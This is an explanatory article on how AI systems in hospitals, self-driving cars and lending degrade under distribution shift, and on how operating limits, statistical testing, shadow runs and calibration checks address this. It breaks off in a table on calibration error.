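# Keeping AI systems safe and reliable under uncertainty and change in health care, transport and finance

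## Why AI systems become unreliable when conditions change

Most AI systems in hospitals, vehicles and banks learn from past records. A hospital's warning system learns from earlier patients' charts, a self-driving car from earlier drives, and a credit model from whether past borrowers repaid their loans. Their owners then apply them to new cases, often for years. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended task within acceptable error, over time and across the conditions in which it is used. It depends partly on the system and partly on how much the world has changed since the records began. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use.

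As an invented example, suppose a hospital runs an alarm that scores 1,000 patients a day for their risk of deteriorating within 24 hours badly enough to need intensive care. On an average day, 20 of them (2%) deteriorate this badly and 980 do not. In tests, the alarm correctly flagged 16 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 49 of the 980. Nurses can therefore expect 65 alarms a day, of which about one in four is right.

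### From past examples to predictions

The alarm is built by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with their answers. In each example, X describes the patient (age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory values) and Y records what happened next. Training starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, compares its predictions with the recorded answers, and changes the numbers step by step to reduce the average error. The result is a function that turns any new X into a probability of Y. Nobody writes a rule about blood pressure, so any such rule exists only in the values of the adjusted numbers.

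Developers then test the function on records that they kept out of training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the usual assumption that all cases are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution P over pairs of X and Y. The developer wants a low expected error under P, and the average error on the test records estimates it. A larger test makes this estimate more precise. But if next year's patients follow a different distribution, the function's expected error on them may differ from its expected error under P, and more test records from P would not reveal the difference.

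*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, states that nobody can trust a machine learning model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. The model still produces an output for such inputs. For example, an alarm trained only on data from adults will still produce a number for a child. Coverage is also hard to define. Two camera images of the same street differ in thousands of pixels, so every new image is in some sense far from every old one, and existing methods have difficulty telling which images are new in a way that matters.

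Ordinary test procedures can hide the problem. Developers often shuffle several years of records and hold back a random part for testing, so the test covers the same years as the training data. This can make a model look more robust than it is, according to *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for describing data shifts. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) instead trained models on data up to a given period and tested them on later periods, using American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. The models that were most accurate within the training period tended to degrade fastest, because they relied on narrow, telling details that were often the ones that changed most. A developer who picks the model with the highest score may therefore be picking a more fragile one. Models built on frozen, broadly pretrained networks were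 somewhat less accurate at first but declined more gradually.

Moving an AI system to a new place can make it unreliable, just as the passage of time can. Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describes one comparison between settings in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, in which the model with the best average score could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

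### Three kinds of shift

Three probabilities can change. P(X) is how often each kind of case arrives, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) is how likely an outcome is for a given kind of case. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses them to define the kinds of shift as follows.

In an input shift, also called covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In a prevalence shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, so cases with a given outcome look as they did before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same case has a different correct answer than before. The hospital cases below follow Guan and colleagues' review, and the road and bank cases are illustrations.

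| | Hospital | Road | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | A model that learned from elderly patients now scores younger ones; the same findings still mean the same illness | A car that learned in a dry city now drives in snow; a pedestrian is still a pedestrian | A lender starts advertising to students; applicants with a given income and debt repay as before |
| Prevalence shift | An outbreak makes a disease more common; the sick look as they did before | In the mating season more deer step into the road; they look and move as they did in summer | After a data theft, fraud makes up a larger share of payments; the frauds follow the old pattern |
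| Concept drift | A new guideline changes which findings count as the disease | A city bans right turns on red; the same scene now calls for waiting | In a recession, borrowers with the same income and debt default more often |

Input shift would not make a perfect model wrong, but real models are approximations that fit best where training cases were plentiful. When rare cases become common, errors on those cases have a larger effect on the model's overall accuracy.

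A prevalence shift can make the alarm less reliable even when the alarm itself has not changed. Suppose the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 2% to 1%, while the alarm still flags 80% of those who deteriorate and 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, it now flags 8 correctly and about 50 wrongly. About one flag in seven is correct, down from one in four. The alarm's stated probabilities also become too high. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of deteriorating shrink by the same factor as the overall odds, here about one half, so a patient whom the alarm scores at 10% now has a risk of about 5%. The alarm has lost its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It still ranks patients in the right order because this factor is the same for all of them.

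Strictly, then, P(Y|X) also changes in a prevalence shift. Concept drift differs in practice because no single correction factor can fix it. If a new treatment rescues patients with low blood pressure but not patients with failing kidneys, the model ranks patients' risk in the wrong order, and the hospital needs new examples with known outcomes to learn the new order.

Shifts rarely happen one at a time. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it began giving false alarms in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients. That shift was sudden, but gradual ones, such as the ageing of a population or changes in medical practice, may go unnoticed for much longer. Guan and colleagues also distinguish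 shifts from single faulty inputs, such as an extreme laboratory value or an unreadable image, which can produce a confident wrong answer even when nothing else has changed.

### What more data can settle, and what it cannot

In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a person may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but more knowledge, such as a dictionary entry, would settle only the second question. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. Two patients with identical charts can fare differently, and collecting more charts like theirs will not let the alarm predict which of them will deteriorate. But this randomness depends on what the charts record, so a new blood test might distinguish the two patients.

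*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data need not reduce epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the textbook account. Its proof uses two kinds of case. All the training data come from the first kind, where the answers are coin flips, while a hidden switch, set once, fixes the answer for the second kind. A single example of the second kind would fully reveal the switch's setting, but even a million more examples of the first kind would reveal nothing about it. Similarly, a hospital that has charts only for adults may be able to learn about children, but not by collecting more adult charts.

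*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers should drop the two-way split because they have given it too many meanings. The distinction is still useful to someone who runs a system, provided they also ask which data would reduce the uncertainty and whether anyone can get them.

Volatility is how fast, how far and how unpredictably conditions change. A fair roulette wheel is random but not volatile, because its odds stay the same. In a volatile setting the odds change, so old data lose their value even when they are plentiful. The changes can be large: default rates on loans in the data of Lending Club, an American online lender, varied between 13% and 27% from year to year, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). A system's own reliability can also fluctuate. *Modeling and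 Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the size of these fluctuations as separate from average performance, and argues that instability can matter as much as a lower average.

### Late answers and shared failures

Nobody can count a system's errors until the correct answers are known. The outcome delay is the time between an output and the point when it can be checked. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives typical delays for four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. For an alarm much like the invented one, which predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the delay is 24 to 72 hours. It is 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for a system that supports diagnosis. Delays are longer in finance, where *Label-Free Detection* puts them at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for loans.

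Delayed feedback and volatile conditions make each other worse. A lender can rely on two-year-old repayment data in a calm market, but if defaults double within a year, it may not find out until it has approved two more years of loans. In the meantime, many teams monitor changes in the model's inputs. This is a poor substitute for measuring performance because, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, input changes correlate only weakly with actual losses of performance.

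Scale also brings the danger of correlated failure, in which many units or systems fail at once from a shared cause. A shift in the data can affect the alarm's scores for every patient in every hospital that runs the same model, whereas a tired nurse misjudges only the patients on one ward. The US Veterans Health Administration uses one algorithm to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans a year. When the pandemic changed how veterans used health care, the algorithm's inputs and outcomes changed across the country. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the decline in the algorithm's performance between 2016 and 2020 resulted in 18,288 additional false positives, meaning people whom the algorithm wrongly put in the high-risk group.

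A system can also alter its own later data. For example, when nurses act on an alarm and the patient recovers, the alarm looks false in the record.

### How common degradation is

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that model quality degraded over time in 91% of the 128 cases they examined. Each case paired one of four standard model types (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with one of 32 datasets: closing prices of 11 stocks, departure delays at 15 airports, waiting times at 4 outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data up to a random date and using it to make predictions for a later date. They then divided the model's error on the later date by its error at the start, so a ratio of 1 means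 that the error did not change.

The 91% is therefore a share of model and dataset pairs in a simulation. None of the models was in use in a hospital or a bank, and nobody maintained them. The pairs are also not a sample of AI systems in use, since 104 of the 128 come from stocks and airports. Vela and colleagues give no cut-off for what counts as degradation, so the 91% may include both slight rises in error and severe failures. They kept only pairs with a good initial fit and data without abrupt changes, which also affected the result, though it is less clear in which direction.

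Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years while their data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model given the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error barely moved but the spread of errors widened, which a team that watches only the average would miss. Training data can also be too old or too scarce. When the same network was trained on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell with the seasons and peaked higher. These results establish that models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to changes in the data. Vela and colleagues also conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from data drift, which seems too strong. If cases are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the expected error of a frozen model does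 not depend on the date, so when a model deteriorates, something in the data must have changed, even if a chart of the data looks stable.

Newer studies follow systems in actual use. Kopanitsa tracked four clinical systems that nobody altered for 18 to 24 months, and all four drifted away from their test results. One was an alarm for patient deterioration. Its ranking ability, measured as the chance that it scores a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71 over the same periods. A system can therefore keep ranking patients fairly well while its probabilities go wrong. The study cannot show how often such systems drift, because it covered only four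 systems at one organisation and excluded those that their owners had retrained.

By contrast, Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the veterans' algorithm between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, however, the share of flagged veterans who were later hospitalised or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. Nearly all of this decline came from the outcome becoming rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0% over the same period. The algorithm always flags the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, and it caught about 48% of the outcomes in both years, so the lower prevalence alone would reduce 18.3% to about 14.4%. The inputs also shifted, but the decline remained when the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most.

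Whether a system appears to have degraded can depend on what is measured. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency patients at an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on records from the next six years. Its ability to rank patients rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the error in its forecast of daily bed demand grew from 0.04 beds to 7.4. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar split in credit data. Models ranked later loans no worse than earlier ones, but their predicted probabilities matched the outcomes less well. Ranking can also worsen. In *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, every model lost performance when it was not updated.

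A falling score does not prove that the model is out of date, because the later cases may be harder to predict, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out. Ji and colleagues had already addressed this problem by training one model on one year's health insurance claims and another on the next year's, then testing both on patients from the later year. They counted a shift only if the newer model did significantly better. Across 1,010 prediction tasks between 2015 and 2020, they found a shift in the population as a whole in 9.7% of tasks, but a search found a shift in at least one subgroup in 93.0%. The search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer after screening begins earlier, so a hospital could not always have identified those patients in advance.

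## Setting operating limits and testing before release

In the insurance study by Ji and colleagues, shifts affected particular groups far more often than the population as a whole. A hospital that buys an alarm therefore needs to know which patients, wards and purposes the test results hold for. Operating limits state in writing who may use a system, for what purposes and under what conditions. Developers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines this domain as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system.

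In many machine learning projects, nobody writes such limits down. According to the National Academies, a model's conditions of use are often only implied by the data its developers happened to have. This also undermines testing, because a test on a sample of cases supports a claim about the population the sample came from. Without a description of that population, nobody can say what the result applies to.

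### Writing the limits

eCARTv5, a commercial alarm for hospital wards, has limits that are fairly easy to read off. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it to predict whether a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They included adults on medical and surgical wards and left out patients who spent their whole stay in intensive care, the emergency department or the labour ward. For the invented hospital alarm, the limits might look like this:

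| | Limits of the invented alarm |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To prompt a nurse to examine a patient who may soon need intensive care; not to decide who gets a bed or who goes home |
| Users | Ward nurses trained on the alarm, and the doctors they call |
| Conditions | Adult general wards; pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate no more than 8 hours old |
| Excluded cases | Patients under 18, pregnant patients, patients receiving only comfort care |
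| Errors that matter most | Missed deteriorations; after those, so many false alarms that nurses stop responding |

Each entry in the operating limits should be something a person or a program can check when a case arrives. "Patients under 18" works as an exclusion, but "unusual patients" is too vague to check. The limits should also state the system's purpose, because the same score can be good enough for one use and not for another. An alarm that ranks patients well but overstates their risks can help a nurse decide whom to see first, but a doctor should not quote its percentages to a family. Excluding some patients makes it easier to test whether the system works for the rest, but the excluded patients get no alarm, so the hospital has to watch them in some other way.

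The entry on errors determines where to set the alarm's threshold. In records from 21 hospitals, eCARTv5 caught 51.8% of deteriorations at its lower threshold, and 9.0% of its flags were correct. At the higher threshold, it caught 38.6%, and 14.2% of its flags were correct. The better threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how many alarms the nurses can answer, so statistics alone cannot determine it.

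Testers should also count false alarms and missed dangers separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time. But if only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention, it missed 2% of them. The paper shows that a log which records only "four failures" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to read it cautiously. It also recommends logging the software version and driving conditions, so that an assessor can pick out the decisions that match the safety claim being assessed.

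### Choosing a target failure rate

No test can show that a system will never fail, so its owner has to decide how much failure is acceptable. The National Academies describe risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. This level differs between a passenger jet and a military aircraft, and engineers cannot set it alone.

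One common way to choose a number is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. Many hospitals already use the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system. In the eCARTv5 study, it caught 49.7% of deteriorations at its usual lower threshold, and 5.4% of its flags were correct, or about 17 false flags for each correct one. eCARTv5 had 10 false flags for each correct one at nearly the same catch rate. A hospital could reasonably require a new alarm to catch at least as many deteriorations as the old score without adding to the nurses' work.

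The car industry has a more formal procedure in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when no part of the car has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind. The example requires that needless braking happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer calculates the collision rate by dividing the number of these collisions in a year by the distance all vehicles drove that year.

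Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers have one rear-end collision per 2 million kilometres. The car may then brake needlessly at most once per 2 million kilometres. This limit is stricter than necessary, because most needless braking causes no collision. If one such event in 20 leads to a collision, the car could brake needlessly once per 100,000 kilometres and still meet the original target for collisions. The test would then be 20 times shorter, because the developer would be counting a more frequent event. But the one-in-20 figure is an estimate, and if it is wrong, the new limit and test length will be wrong too.

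The National Academies note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while standards for safety-critical software aim for failure rates below one in a billion. They conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap, so engineers have to assume the model will often be wrong when they design the rest of the system.

### How much evidence a target takes

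Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

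p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3% (2.95% by the exact formula). The statistician Hanley set out the rule in a 1983 paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later urged every surgeon to learn it, because a surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death may still be using a technique that kills one patient in ten.

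*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means a run with this few failures would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true failure rate were above the bound. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To claim that probability, a tester must use Bayesian statistics, which requires a view of the likely failure rate before the test begins.

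The rule of three requires a lot of testing when failures must be rare. Showing that a self-driving car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, which showed only that they caused fewer than about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 200 times the human rate. Commercial robotaxis have since driven much further, but they drove those miles after release.

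Even 300 million miles may not be enough for a good car to pass. If its true rate is half the limit, the developer should expect 1.5 deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none is only 22%. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some deaths. Betschinske and colleagues give the general formula, which assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, it leads to these figures:

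| Deaths allowed in the test | Miles needed | Chance that a car with half the limit's death rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 22% |
| 1 | 474 million | 31% |
| 2 | 630 million | 39% |
| 5 | 1,051 million | 57% |

The developer has to pick a row before the test starts. A developer who plans for no deaths, sees one, and then drives another 174 million miles has given an unsafe car two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly passing it above 5%. Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

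The rule also depends on the trials being independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption and gives the system a separate probability of failing right after a failure. Correlation is common in practice. A thousand drives along one sunny road, or a thousand scores from the same few patients, give less evidence than a thousand independent trials. In one dataset, eCARTv5 produced 133 million scores from 1.8 million hospital stays. Churpek and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a method that treats all the scores from one stay as a group, and got similar results.

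The invented alarm fails often enough for its failures to be counted directly. Suppose the hospital tests it on ten days of records with 200 deteriorations, and the alarm catches 160. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorations it catches, is 80%. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. If the hospital had decided beforehand that it needed a sensitivity of at least 75%, this test would not quite have established that.

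The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends much more on the number of patients who deteriorate than on the total number of patients. Over the same ten days, there were 9,800 daily scores for patients who did not deteriorate. If the alarm wrongly flagged 5% of these, the interval around that figure would be only about 4.6% to 5.4%. To narrow the interval for sensitivity to 3 percentage points either side, the hospital would need about 680 deteriorations, which would take 34 days. Estimates for small groups are less precise. If 20 of the 200 deteriorating patients were on dialysis and the alarm caught 16 of them, the sensitivity would again be 80%, but a method suited to small samples gives an interval of 58% to 92%.

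### Why an update or a new setting weakens old evidence

All these calculations count trials of one system under one set of conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if the testers ran the same version of the software, because retraining can change millions of a model's numbers at once. An update that fixes errors in snow may cause new ones in rain, and miles driven without failure on the old version cannot rule this out. Betschinske and colleagues add that when a serious failure occurs during a test, the developer must modify the system and start a new test. A company that updates its software every month would never finish a test that takes more than ten years.

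Throwing away all the old evidence seems wasteful, though, when little has changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. In its example, a car has driven in a city through the winter without failing, and the assessor wants to be confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios (short stretches of driving, such as a turn across traffic). Difficult conditions make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. For each season, the assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Many sets of prior beliefs fit these assumptions, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any of them leads to.

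With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor can be 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The numbers are illustrative, and most of the final confidence comes from the 80% that the assessor assumed at the start. Without that assumption, the rule of three would require 3,000 clean summer scenarios. The method also applies only when conditions change and the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work. The method would give little help to a company moving from summer to winter, because the company has no good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse.

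### Testing on later periods and other sites

The easiest way to test how a system copes with change is to train it on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones. This shows how the model's performance would have changed in one place over that period, including the effects of changes that nobody noticed at the time, but not of changes that have not happened yet. Developers can also spoil the test by adjusting the model each time they see the result, because the later records then become part of the training.

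The definition of a correct answer may change too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models that had learned the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Testers comparing scores from before and after such a change have to apply one definition to both periods, or they can't separate the model's errors from the effect of the new definition.

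Testing on data from other sites shows whether the model learned something about patients in general or only about the habits of one hospital. WILDS, an early and influential benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, brought together ten datasets in which the test data came from different hospitals, cameras, regions or periods than the training data. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the new sources, and the methods then available for handling shifts did not close the gap. WILDS made the problem measurable, but a hospital cannot learn from a fixed public benchmark how a particular alarm will perform on its own wards.

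In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 572 studies, published before December 2023, of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had tested a model at a hospital that contributed no training data. The models' AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals. AUROC is the usual measure of ranking ability, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, and the changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

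These figures may not apply to all such models, because the 84 studies that included an outside test may differ from the 488 that did not, and 70 of the 84 used one or both of the same two American databases. The review also measured only ranking, not how far the stated probabilities were off. Studies often omit this second check, called calibration. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, compares 13 models of kidney failure, and 11 of the studies behind them did not report calibration. One model's AUROC fell from 0.936 in its own data to between 0.823 and 0.833 elsewhere. Another scored 0.720 in its own data, 0.577 in one outside dataset and 0.798 in a second, so testing it on either outside dataset alone would have been misleading.

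The choice of when to test a model can matter as much as the choice of hospital. Many researchers test sepsis models a fixed number of hours before the illness begins, but in practice the alarm runs at all hours and nurses do not know when sepsis will begin. A 2025 review of 91 studies, *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, found a median AUROC of 0.886 in tests six hours before onset, compared with 0.783 in tests at other hospitals that covered patients' whole stays. The median of a separate score, which rewards timely alarms and penalises late and false ones, fell from 0.381 in the developers' own data to −0.164 in outside data. A system that never raises an alarm would score zero, so the typical model scored worse at a new hospital than having no alarm.

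A model can perform well at sites other than those where it was trained. Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 on data from Illinois and tested it in three health systems across Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Its overall AUROC was 0.834, ranging from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three systems. At the lowest-scoring system, an older, simpler version of the alarm did slightly better, at 0.812. Staff there also seem to have recorded breathing rates, which are among the model's most important inputs, less often. A buyer can check for such differences in record-keeping before running any test.

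A hospital that builds a tool only for itself may not need outside data to test it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the intended use. It recommends testing a local tool on later local records and then in a trial run on live cases, and testing a tool meant for many hospitals at several of them.

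### Simulating what the records lack

Records contain few examples of rare, dangerous events, so car developers stage them in simulators or on test tracks. They might simulate a child running out from behind a parked van, varying the speeds, distances and light. This can reveal failures that would take millions of miles of driving to encounter by chance. Turning the results into a failure rate is harder. If the car hits the child in 2% of simulated runs, and this scenario makes up 1 in 10,000 of the scenarios on real roads, it adds 2 failures per million scenarios to the overall rate. That rate is only as accurate as the estimates of how often each scenario occurs, and it leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

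Zhao and colleagues raise several doubts about relying on scenario tests. Developers have no agreed point at which to stop testing, because the combinations of speed, weather and traffic are practically endless. Nobody can yet calculate the margin of error that results from the differences between a simulator and the road. Fixing a large number of bugs also does not prove that the car has become much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software which found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ordinary driving reveals the faults that occur often, which are usually the ones most worth fixing. Their models show that neither scenario testing nor ordinary driving is always better. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the car supplier Continental funded, reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests, including simulation, and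 concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the system responds. A tester of the hospital alarm could cut off the feed of breathing rates, swap two patients' blood results, or send temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. eCARTv5, for instance, fills a gap with the patient's last recorded value and treats physically impossible values as missing. An injected fault would show whether such rules work, or whether a patient whose monitor has come loose keeps a reassuring score for hours. The tester knows the right response in advance, so there is no need to wait for patient outcomes. The test cannot show how often such faults happen in practice.

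Fault injection is especially useful when a design relies on backups. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this reasoning holds only if the sensors share no cause of failure. A tester can look for shared causes by exposing two cameras to low sunlight at the same time, or by cutting a power supply they share.

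Stress scenarios put a whole system under pressure at once, including the people who work with it. Suppose an epidemic triples the number of deteriorating patients on the invented wards from 20 to 60 a day. It also makes many other patients look sicker, so the alarm wrongly flags 15% of the patients who are not deteriorating, instead of 5%. Nurses would then have to answer 189 alarms a day instead of 65, with 48 of them real and 141 false, while some of the nurses are ill themselves. The alarm still catches 80% of deteriorations in this calculation, but the ward may not be able to act on them. Testers can use the exercise to find the point at which the arrangements break down, but not to estimate how likely such an epidemic is, because they chose the numbers themselves.

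For systems that read medical images, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends that developers document stress tests with abnormal inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see the output.

### Shadow deployment and staged release

In shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. This tests it on current patients and on the hospital's real data feeds, with their delays and gaps. It also prevents responses to alarms from distorting the error count, because nurses don't see the alarms and so can't change a patient's outcome by acting on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this stage to count how often the hospital receives patients the model does not support, which directly checks the operating limits.

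AI systems tend to perform worse in shadow mode than in earlier tests. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. Its developers ran it in shadow mode on 884 notes from May to July 2025. It performed worse than it had on older notes, and they attributed the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. Its severity grades matched those of human reviewers in 62% of the notes.

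The length of a shadow run matters as well as the number of cases. The invented hospital would see 200 deteriorations in ten days, but a ten-day run in June would not show how the model performs in flu season. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London spent six months running a model on 1,052 admissions to predict how long children with heart disease would stay. Hospitals have little to guide them in such choices, as a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance for silent trials in health care.

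*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run cannot directly establish whether a system reduces anyone's workload. A silent run also cannot show whether nurses will trust the alarm too much, ignore it, or respond in time. Testing these effects requires showing people the output. Many systems are never even tested on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found prospective evidence in only 3 of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care.

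In a staged release, the hospital switches the alarm on for one ward and extends it only if the results meet conditions that it set beforehand. This limits the harm from a failure, but the hospital learns more slowly. A ward with 50 patients would have about one deterioration a day, so it would take 200 days to collect the 200 cases that the earlier test gathered in ten days. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that ties each expansion of a self-driving fleet to the evidence so far. The developer calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance that the fleet will run without failure for a limited period ahead, and that bound rises as the fleet drives more without failure.

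Errors become harder to count once the system acts. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been needless. Salako and Muhammad note that assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation that may itself be wrong. A hospital has a better option, which is to introduce the alarm to wards in random order. During the rollout, some wards have the alarm and others do not, so the hospital can more confidently attribute differences in deaths or emergency transfers to the alarm. Fosset and colleagues caution that conventional randomised trials usually take a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date, and they favour trials that researchers can adapt as the model changes.

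## Making a system recognise when it is unsure

Even a carefully tested system will give some wrong answers within its operating limits. These errors do less harm if the output shows which answers are doubtful, so that a person or a simpler rule can take over those cases. Engineers can identify doubtful answers from the model's output probabilities, from disagreement among several models, or by checking whether an input resembles the training data. Most of these methods rely on new cases being like old ones, so they tend to become less reliable when conditions change.

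### Checking and correcting stated probabilities

If the invented hospital alarm gives patients a 60% risk, about 60 of every 100 such patients should deteriorate. To check this, a tester groups the scores into bins and compares the average stated risk in each bin with the share of patients who did deteriorate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

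ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |observed share − average stated probability|

Ten days of scores from the alarm, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Stated risk | Scores | Average stated risk | Patients who deteriorated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
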